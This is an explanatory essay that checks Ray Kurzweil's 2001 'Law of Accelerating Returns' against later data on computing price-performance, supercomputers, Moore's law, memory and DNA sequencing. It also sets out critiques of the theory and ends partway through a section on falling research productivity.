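# Ray Kurzweil's "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001) Checked Against Later Progress

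## What did Kurzweil claim in 2001, and how does his argument work?

*The Law of Accelerating Returns*, a 2001 essay by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that technology improves exponentially, that the rate of improvement is itself rising, and that the steady progress of computer chips is one instance of a pattern as old as life on Earth. Kurzweil used this argument to make forecasts for the twenty-first century, including dates by which $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain. The essay contains curves fitted to past data, a law meant to explain the curves, and forecasts that extend them. These can fail separately, because a curve may hold for a century with no law behind it and a forecast may come true for reasons Kurzweil never gave.

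By 2001 Kurzweil had led the development of a machine that read print aloud for blind people, a music synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano, and commercial speech-recognition software. He had also founded and sold four AI businesses, according to the biographical note in *The Singularity*, a text of his on the website Edge. His interest in forecasting came out of that work. Kurzweil recalled in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that he had concluded most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so he began to model how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving.

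Kurzweil had already introduced the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a best-seller in 1999. The essay began as a summary of his next book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Molloy (2001), in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, preserved a copy of the essay in a message of 24 February 2001, and that copy has the title "The Singularity is Near: A Book Précis". According to a magazine profile, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), the book was expected within a year, but it came out in 2005. The book's appendix reworks the essay's mathematics.

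### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time is constant. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. Kurzweil illustrates this with the tale of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Halfway across the board, the emperor owes about four billion grains, one large field's worth, and at the end he owes 18 million trillion. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance since the Second World War, which put computing at about the middle of the board.

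Kurzweil thought most forecasters mistakenly extend the current pace of change in a straight line, because any short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. He called this the "intuitive linear" view. His example is the early Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everyone noticed, although the growth factor was the same.

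The best-known exponential trend in technology is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel. Moore observed in the mid-1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Kurzweil added that smaller circuits also run faster, so computing power roughly quadrupled in that time. He wrote that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, because transistor features would by then be only a few atoms wide. In much of the essay, he argues that computing would keep improving anyway.

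### The argument in steps

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of evolution. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage. DNA made it possible to record the results of evolutionary experiments, which sped up later ones. Similarly, engineers use computers to design better computers. Because the tools keep improving, each step should take less time than the one before. In his timeline, the first cells took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and fire and the wheel tens of thousands. By the year 1000 a major technical change took a century or two, and by 2001, he wrote, only a few years.

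In another feedback loop, people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil claims that this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. The result is double exponential growth, in which doubling times shrink instead of staying constant.

One objection to Kurzweil's argument is that exponential growth runs out, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil agrees that this happens to any single technical approach to a task, which he calls a paradigm. A paradigm follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it nears its limit. In his account, another paradigm then takes over and starts its own S-curve, and the successive S-curves add up to unbroken exponential growth.

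*Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004), a restatement of the theory, explains more fully how one paradigm replaces another. As a paradigm matures, pressure builds for a replacement and research money flows towards it, so the successor is usually working in some niche before anyone badly needs it. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. This is a good reason to expect people to look for a successor, but a weaker reason to expect them to find one on schedule, so the argument relies on the historical record for the timing.

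Kurzweil wrote that an evolutionary process draws on two relatively unbounded resources. One is its own accumulated order, or information that fits a purpose. The other is the disorder of its surroundings, which keeps supplying new options through mutations in biology and through human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepted that matter and energy set some final limit to computation but thought it was a couple of centuries away.

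### The chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which plots each machine's speed per $1,000 in inflation-adjusted dollars. He preferred this measure, price-performance, to a count of transistors because it also reflects improvements in computer design, such as processors that work on several instructions at once.

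The machines fall into five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, like those of the 1890 US census
- machines built from relays, such as wartime codebreaking equipment
- vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
- computers with separate transistors, which served the first space launches
- integrated circuits, the only paradigm to which Moore's law applies

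The price-performance of computing was improving exponentially decades before anyone made a chip, and the trend had continued through five paradigms. Kurzweil expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

He drew the chart on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but the points curved upwards. By his reading, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He gives no date for the change from two years to one. To show that the trend was not unique to computing, he also charted computer memory, communications and the number of Internet hosts, and cited DNA sequencing and miniaturisation.

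### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will produce about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Kurzweil based this figure not on the one-year doubling of computing but on the overall rate of technical progress, which he called the paradigm-shift rate and took to be doubling every ten years.

The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If the rate doubles each decade, it stands at 2 times today's rate after ten years, 4 times after twenty, and 1,024 times after a hundred. Counting every decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives

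10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the total because the rate is lower for most of each decade. If the rate rises continuously, integrating 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100 gives about 14,800 years of progress. The essay's claim of a century's progress in the first 25 years comes from the same shortcut: 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. With continuous growth, the first 25 years produce about 67 years of progress, and reaching 100 takes about 30 years.

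Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century's progress was equal to 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and revised this to about 20 years in 2004. The shortcut, run backwards, also gives 20. The difference matters little, because if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, each century has 1,024 times as much progress as the one before, whichever way it is counted. The weak point is the ten-year doubling time itself, which nobody can check the way they can check a price per calculation, because Kurzweil does not say how to measure the overall rate of technical progress.

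### The growth model

A sidebar turns the argument into equations for computing. It has three variables: V is computing power per unit cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and N is spending on computation. The first assumption is that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C₁W

The second is that knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing at work, which is spending times power per unit cost:

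dW/dt = C₂NV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂N × W. If spending is constant, knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate, so it follows an ordinary exponential, W = W₀ exp(C₁C₂N × t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. V grows at the same rate. Kurzweil calls this "a 'regular Moore's Law.'"

Now let spending grow exponentially too, as N = N₀b^t, with b the factor by which it grows each year. Writing k for C₁C₂N₀, the equation becomes

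dW/dt = k × b^t × W

Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp( k(b^t − 1) / ln b )

This is a true double exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate of W is k × b^t, which rises by a factor of b every year.

That is not the solution in the essay. Kurzweil printed W = C₁C₂ × (C₃^(C₆t))^(C₇t) and described it as a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression reduces to C₃^(C₆C₇t²), the exponential of a quadratic. It does accelerate, only far more slowly. Its growth rate rises by equal additions, going 1, 2, 3, 4 over equal intervals, where a double exponential would go 1, 2, 4, 8. The February 2001 copy that Molloy saved has the same formula, so the mistake was there from the start and did not creep in when someone later reformatted the page. The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating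 Returns Revisited* (2005), has a correct solution. (In the book's acknowledgements Kurzweil thanks Paul Linsay for reviewing the mathematics.)

The assumption that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W) is open to question. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) used the same two variables but began from the idea that innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better algorithm that halves the work and a better circuit that doubles the speed together make a computation four times as fast. V is then exponential in W. If computers also do all the research, so that knowledge grows in proportion to V, computing power becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. Computing power still became infinite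 at a finite date with V = W², and only when he reduced the relation to V = W did the model give ordinary exponential growth.

Kurzweil's model uses that tamest case, which he called conservative because innovations multiply, the same reason Moravec gave. Nothing in this case ever becomes infinite, so Kurzweil's "singularity" is not one in the mathematical sense. He defines it as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He says explicitly that growth rates will stay finite, but that the change will look like a break to people of present-day intelligence. In the 2005 appendix, he explains that he rejects the explosive versions because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite.

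### From the formula to the dates

For the forecasts Kurzweil used a formula fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

cps per $1,000 = 10^( 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11 )

Here cps means calculations per second. The formula gives about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. If the formula is extended past 2000, the doubling time falls to eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2050.

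The fitted formula is a true double exponential, so the algebra mistake did not affect the dates. It has the same shape as the model's correct solution, but the numbers fit badly. In the model, the growth rate of V is proportional to spending. In the fitted formula, that growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the century, so spending on computing should also have risen only 3.4-fold, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Yet Kurzweil describes a computer industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue. The curve is therefore best read as a fit to data, and the model as a possible explanation for its shape.

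To convert computing speed into brains, Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections per neuron by 200 calculations per second in each connection. The product is 2 × 10^16 cps. For the human race he multiplied again by ten billion people, which gives 2 × 10^26. Four dates follow:

| Milestone | cps per $1,000 needed | Year in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 |
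| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10^21 | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10^26 | 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10^31 | 2059 |

The formula crosses each threshold during the year given. Kurzweil is less precise elsewhere in the essay, where he says personal computers will match the brain "by around 2020". Under the formula, $1,000 would buy about 6 per cent of a brain's computing capacity in that year.

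Kurzweil considered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity generous, but he thought its accuracy mattered little because, on a curve this steep, even large errors delay the predicted date relatively little. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing than he assumed, the delay is about 9 years. A factor of a million adds 17 years, and a factor of a billion adds 24. The 2005 appendix halves the estimate to 10^16 and keeps the first three dates unchanged. The same errors would cause longer delays if the acceleration ended and doubling times stopped shrinking or lengthened.

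In an easily missed note, Kurzweil says that his projections from 2000 onwards count the simple operations of a neural network as calculations. He took these to be at least 100 times cheaper than the operations of an ordinary processor, a factor he equated with about six years of progress. The essay does not specify how precise a calculation has to be, so whether and when hardware reached the first milestone is open to argument.

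All four dates are about hardware. Kurzweil wrote that computing capacity was necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and that the software would come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. He gave no year for the result. The two dates most often linked with his name, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, are not in the essay.

The dates 2029 and 2045 come from Kurzweil's other writings and statements. In his 2005 book, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, by the end of the 2020s. In 2002 he had bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass by 2029, with $20,000 at stake, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) attributes both dates to him, with 2045 as the year by which people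 will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2001 essay's closest forecast is about total capacity, in calculations per second. It predicts that nonbiological thinking will overtake that of all human brains together before 2030 and vastly exceed it "well before the middle of this century".

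## Did computing follow the predicted curve?

Like Kurzweil, Gray (1999) saw accelerating growth in the history of computing. In *What Next?*, his Turing Award lecture, he plotted performance against price from 1890 onwards and saw three periods of growth. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Gray defined performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so machines got credit for handling longer numbers.

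Kurzweil gives a doubling time of three years for the early decades and Gray gives seven, but both found that doubling times shrank. Gray attributed the yearly doubling to annual improvements of 60 per cent in hardware and 40 per cent in software. Hardware alone therefore doubled about every 18 months, slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil read off his chart of machines.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the bend statistically. They used six measures from an existing historical database: storage density, bandwidth and calculation speed, and the cost-adjusted version of each. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Each contains only record-setters, so gaps in the data on ordinary machines do little harm. To each series they fitted the curve

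y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is the measure, t is time, and the other three letters are numbers to estimate. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is faster than exponential, and the doubling time shrinks until it reaches zero at a finite date. Nagy and colleagues also allowed for runs of errors in the same direction, which would otherwise make the result look more certain than it is. λ came out significantly below zero for all six measures, so they rejected the plain exponential every time.

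This supports Kurzweil on acceleration, but other curves bend upwards too. Nagy and colleagues compared the curve above with a double exponential and with two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials beat the curve above on five measures, and the curve above beat the double exponential on four. The double exponential therefore ranked third, but the margins were too small to be conclusive, and Nagy and colleagues thought it might still turn out to predict best.

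The choice of curve matters far more for forecasting than for describing past progress. If two joined exponentials are the right fit, computing sped up once and then kept a constant doubling time, so past progress gives no reason to expect doubling times to keep shrinking.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi argued that chips had never followed any of the common versions of Moore's law. In 1965 Moore described the number of components on the most economical chips as doubling every year. In 1975 he described the number on the most complex chips as doubling every two years. By the 1990s people were saying that the computing power available at a fixed cost doubled every 18 months. Tuomi thought the law had become popular partly because supporters could choose whichever interpretation and data suited them. The economist Arnold Kling noted that Tuomi's data implied a doubling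 time closer to three years, and that this made a great difference to Kurzweil's forecasts. Over 22 years, doubling every 18 months multiplies computing power by about 26,000, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about 160.

Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two of his own computers "never really existed". One was a machine he used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, and the other was a $2,000 machine that ran 4,000 times as fast. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber argue that the two men were using "exponential" in different senses. Tuomi meant growth at a constant percentage rate, Kurzweil meant something much looser, and Tuomi had never claimed that growth was linear. Kurzweil's two computers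 prove an enormous gain, but they cannot show whether the rate was steady in between, and his forecasts depend on the rate.

### Doubling times since 2001

The essay's formula implies a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. Actual hardware improved more slowly. The research group Epoch AI collected prices and speeds for 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021, and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Manufacturers first designed GPUs for drawing images, but the chips also suit AI because they perform many calculations in parallel. A later Epoch AI study of the AI chips that customers bought from 2023 to 2025 found a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

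In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) examined NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. They found that speed per dollar grew by 40.8 per cent a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3 per cent for 32-bit. They did not adjust prices for inflation, and doing so would raise both figures slightly.

| Chips and arithmetic | Period | Doubling time of speed per dollar |
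|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| AI chips bought, all precisions on one scale | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs with few 64-bit units, 64-bit | 2008–2025 | 14.4 years |

Much of the spread comes from numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed. In 2016 Nvidia built 16-bit arithmetic into its hardware, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in a single operation. Together these changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. AI developers got the full benefit because AI works with less precise arithmetic. Scientists who need 64-bit precision gained much less, because Nvidia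 devoted more of each chip to AI. Chips already offer 4-bit arithmetic, so designers cannot keep halving the number of bits for much longer.

The measured rate also depends on which chips are counted. In Epoch AI's older data, speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers used and every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU available each month. The newer study weights chips by how much customers spent on them, which makes growth uneven. Speed per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data with one such jump in the middle are weak evidence for any long-run rate. Still, even the low end of the confidence interval, 1.4 years, is longer than the doubling time Kurzweil's formula had already reached in 2000.

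### What $1,000 bought in 2025

The formula gives about 5 × 10^16 cps per $1,000 for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the average AI chip bought at the end of that year delivered 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Bit-operations are Gray's measure, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. That comes to 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second for $1,000, or 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

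Kurzweil's $1,000 is in 2001 dollars. US consumer prices have risen by about 85 per cent since then, so it is equivalent to about $1,850 at the end of 2025, which buys 3.2 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second. His formula gives a figure about 155 times higher.

The milestone of one brain for $1,000, due in 2023, needs 2 × 10^16 cps. On this count, hardware at the end of 2025 supplied under 2 per cent of that. Counting every bit-operation as a calculation, which is about the most generous count possible, raises the total to 2.6 × 10^15 cps, or 13 per cent. Google's TPU v6e, the best-value chip in the data, reaches about a third of the milestone on the same generous count, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its suppliers, not what an outside buyer would pay. All the hardware figures are theoretical peaks for the chip alone.

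Kurzweil's note about simple neural-network calculations does not eliminate the gap between the predicted curve and later progress, because 8-bit operations are the kind of calculation he had in mind.

If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 would have bought about 4.4 × 10^15 cps in 2025. The absence of the acceleration Kurzweil expected therefore explains a factor of about 11 in the shortfall, and growth slower than the 2000 rate explains a further factor of about 13. At a constant doubling time of 1.7 years, the average AI chip would reach the milestone in about 2036. Even so, $1,000 bought roughly 100,000 times as many calculations in 2025 as the formula gives for 2000, although today's calculations are simpler. A straight-line extrapolation of 1990s progress would have been far less accurate than Kurzweil's forecast.

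Kurzweil's later forecasts are hard to reconcile with one another. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives a timeline in which $1,000 buys 10^16 cps by 2020, slightly ahead of the formula. But according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast was that 10^17 cps would arrive only in the early 2030s, whereas the formula predicts it around the end of 2025. At the recent pace, hardware would reach that level in about 2040.

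Some people who update Kurzweil's chart think the trend has held. The LessWrong post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* added a 2023 consumer graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, and found the trend "essentially unabated". AMD launched the card at $269 with a peak speed of about 22 trillion 32-bit operations per second. In 2001 dollars, that is about 1.4 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000, or about one seventy-fifth of the formula's value for 2023. The investor Steve Jurvetson has also extended the chart several times, and in steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) he wrote that computing capacity had compounded for as long as anyone can measure it. It did compound, but the formula rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so even a hundredfold miss takes up less than a tenth of the chart's height.

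Kurzweil's own update shows the same gap. The price-performance chart in his book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) ends with a Google chip from 2023 at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. Adjusted for inflation, that is nearly 50 times lower than his 2001 formula predicted.

### Supercomputers and the size of a brain

Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the computing capacity of one human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2010. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Its leader in November 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, performed about 2.6 × 10^15 operations per second, about an eighth of the target. Tianhe-2 passed the target in June 2013 with 3.4 × 10^16, a record listed in *Computer performance by orders of magnitude*. Supercomputers therefore reached the target about three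 years later than he expected. Kurzweil also cited a projection that IBM's Blue Gene would reach 10^15 by 2005. It reached about 2.8 × 10^14 that year, and no machine on the list passed 10^15 until 2008.

A 64-bit test may seem too strict for a forecast about simple neural calculations, but a lower-precision test would have helped the forecast less in 2010 than it would now, because Nvidia's GPUs then had no special hardware for 16-bit arithmetic. VentureBeat's *MIPS to exaflops in just 40 years* also warns against comparing an AI machine's 4-bit or 8-bit speed with a scientific machine's 64-bit speed. By November 2024 the leading supercomputer, El Capitan, ran at 1.72 × 10^18 calculations per second, 86 times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. Supercomputers stayed closer to his schedule than $1,000 machines did partly because their owners could spend more.

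These verdicts all rely on Kurzweil's figure for the brain, and other estimates vary enormously. Another estimate from 2001 put the computing needed to simulate a brain in real time at 3.7 × 10^16. In a 2008 roadmap for copying brains into software, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put a simulation of individual neurons firing at about 10^18. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith instead asked how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil lowered his own figure to 10^14, which is 1/200 of the figure in the essay.

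If the brain performs 10^14 operations per second, the average AI chip had reached the brain milestone by early 2023, measured in 8-bit operations per $1,000 of 2001 money. But this lower estimate also moves the formula's date earlier, to 2016, so hardware was still late. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, the formula's date is 2019, and the average chip at the end of 2025 supplied about a third of what was needed. With 10^18, the date is 2028, and at the recent pace hardware would take until about 2045. A low enough estimate supports the claim that $1,000 now buys a brain's worth of computing, but none of these estimates puts hardware on the predicted curve.

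### The end of Moore's law and what came next

Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. Gains in processor speed slowed much earlier. In *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, Zhang (2022) explains that each new generation of processors used to gain about 40 per cent in performance from a faster clock, the signal that paces a chip's operations, and another 41 per cent from designs that used the extra transistors. Multiplied together, these gains doubled performance. Engineers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip because smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, a rule called Dennard scaling that failed around 2005.

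Clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004, and manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead. Kurzweil missed this change, and his 2005 book still included an industry roadmap's projection of clock speeds to 2016. MIRI points out that actual speeds fell far short of it.

Transistors kept shrinking, but more slowly. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* found that density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, and according to Zhang, doubling now takes more than three years. Kurzweil wrote in the essay that technology in general was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension each decade, which for a flat chip means density doubling every two years. If density doubles every three years, the factor is about 3.2.

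In *The End of Moore's Law*, Rodney Brooks declared the law over after fifty years. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes *The Economist*, which wrote in December 2023 that the law was "at once dead and alive". If Moore's law means a doubling every two years, Kurzweil's deadline of 2019 was about right, but his reason was wrong. He expected features a few atoms wide, whereas neighbouring transistors on the most advanced chips are still roughly 50 nanometres apart, about 200 silicon atoms.

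Improvements in computing have also come with higher prices and power use. In the heyday of Moore's law, processors improved without large increases in either. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by 14.8 per cent a year. The power rating of the top model rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Performance still rose faster than price. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 did and performs about 200 times as well, according to Epoch AI.

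Price-performance kept rising mostly because of specialisation. Computing moved from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to chips built for neural networks, and much of it switched to numbers with fewer bits. Jurvetson counts these moves as shifts from one technology to another, in keeping with Kurzweil's theory. But the paradigms on Kurzweil's chart differ in their basic components, and a GPU is still an integrated circuit, so by that standard computing is still in the fifth paradigm.

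Three-dimensional chip construction did arrive, mainly in memory. In 2016 Nvidia began fitting its data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips on top of one another close to the processor. The top model's memory bandwidth more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second. The future of stacking is less clear for processors. The computer architect John Hennessy put a question mark after "3D integration" in 2026 lecture slides on what will drive computing after 2025.

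Carbon nanotubes have done worse and have not displaced silicon. Jurvetson, an investor in the company Nantero, reported in steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016) that it was raising money to increase production of nanotube memory chips. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, when commercial silicon chips had billions. No one is close to building the cubic inch of nanotube circuitry that Kurzweil thought would outperform the brain a millionfold.

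### Memory and DNA sequencing

Kurzweil also charted computer memory, where progress has slowed more than in calculation. For twenty years, makers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years. After 1998, MIRI reports, capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled once. Hard drive prices per gigabyte had fallen for about thirty years before floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat until at least 2014. On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9 per cent a year from 2007 to 2025, a rate that doubles it every eight years. AI programs constantly move numbers between memory and processor, so slow progress in memory can leave a fast processor idle.

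For a time, DNA sequencing improved faster than anything in computing. The essay gives no formula for it, but recounts that critics of the human genome project had said it would take thousands of years at the speeds available when it began. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost halved every 14 months on average, but very unevenly. Between late 2007 and late 2011, as laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, it fell from about $7 million to under $8,000, halving every five months. From 2015 to 2022, it halved only about every five years.

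## Is there a law behind the curves?

DNA sequencing costs fell steeply for four years and later fell slowly. Kurzweil's theory can fit both periods, because a paradigm's S-curve has a steep part and a flat part, but it could also have fit them in the reverse order. A law that fits either order may describe trends without explaining them.

### Can anything refute it?

The essay does not specify how long a plateau may last before it counts against the law, or how new a technique must be to count as a new paradigm. If progress slows, a supporter can say the next paradigm is late, and if it then recovers, they can call whatever caused the recovery the new paradigm, as Jurvetson did with GPUs.

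The law's scope is also flexible. Kurzweil wrote that it "applies to all of technology" and that people can measure it most precisely in information technologies. But many technologies have not improved exponentially. In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), gave the example of transport, where the average American was spending more time in the car getting to work and the shops than a generation earlier.

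In MIT Technology Review in 2011, Kurzweil defended a narrower version of the law, limited to particular measures such as the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. He argued that overall progress is predictable even though single research projects are not, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas but not the path of one molecule. The comparison makes the law seem better founded than it is, because physicists can calculate a gas's pressure from the motion of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil's model gives no doubling time until someone fits it to past data.

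Still, the narrower version is testable. It implies that doubling times for computing price-performance should keep shrinking. They did not shrink in the two decades after 2001, which counts against the law. The claim that computing keeps improving exponentially at some rate has survived, but a forecaster could have made that claim by extending Moore's law, without a theory of evolution.

### Who picks the milestones?

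Kurzweil used data on prices and speeds for computers, and lists of milestones for the rest of history. The milestones run from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and the gaps between them get shorter.

People know far more about recent events than about remote ones, and that alone can produce the pattern. Suppose a historian picks one milestone from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on. The gaps are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million, each a tenth of the one before. On a chart like Kurzweil's, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points form a nearly perfect straight line whatever the events were. A historian who followed the same rule in the year 1000 would have found history accelerating towards that year.

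Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to suit himself. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted milestones from 15 lists, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. This answers the charge well, but it does little to address the more general problem that everyone who compiled a list was looking back from roughly the same date, with the same limited knowledge of the distant past.

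The physicist Theodore Modis had collected many of these lists, and he drew the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all milestones were equally important, which makes the complexity added at each step inversely proportional to the gap that follows. Shorter gaps therefore mean faster-growing complexity by definition. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the result and preferred the S-curve. On his reading, change is now about as fast as it will ever be and will slow from here.

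Kurzweil usually answers that S-curves describe single paradigms, and that new paradigms keep the whole process going. The milestones can't show whether he is right, because the first half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Modis's alternative is no better supported. One of his corollaries was that the universe is about halfway through its life, but a list of milestones is weak evidence for that.

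### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in MIT Technology Review in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045 unless science accelerated enormously.

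Paul Allen and Mark Greaves doubted that progress would accelerate as Kurzweil predicted, and their reason was what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) set beside Kurzweil's law, they wrote that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. If so, better tools also uncover harder problems, and the two effects may cancel out.

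Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than the brain itself, because the genome has to specify it. By his estimate, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and about half of that describes the brain. Since 25 million bytes is too little to specify trillions of circuits individually, he concluded that the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns. He also denied that software improves slowly. On one benchmark problem in production planning, computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

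The genome's size limits how much separate design the brain can contain, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people studied the game for centuries without mastering it. The genome also describes how to grow a brain, which then spends years learning, so much of what an adult knows is not in those 25 million bytes. The planning benchmark is impressive, but it covers only one problem. AI developers have since made most of their progress by training neural networks on data, without a detailed map of the brain, so the difficulty of neuroscience has held them back less than either side of this debate would have expected.

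### Falling research productivity

Allen and Greaves had no measurements of their brake. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb later measured something close to it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the effective number of researchers working on it. To get that number, they divided research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

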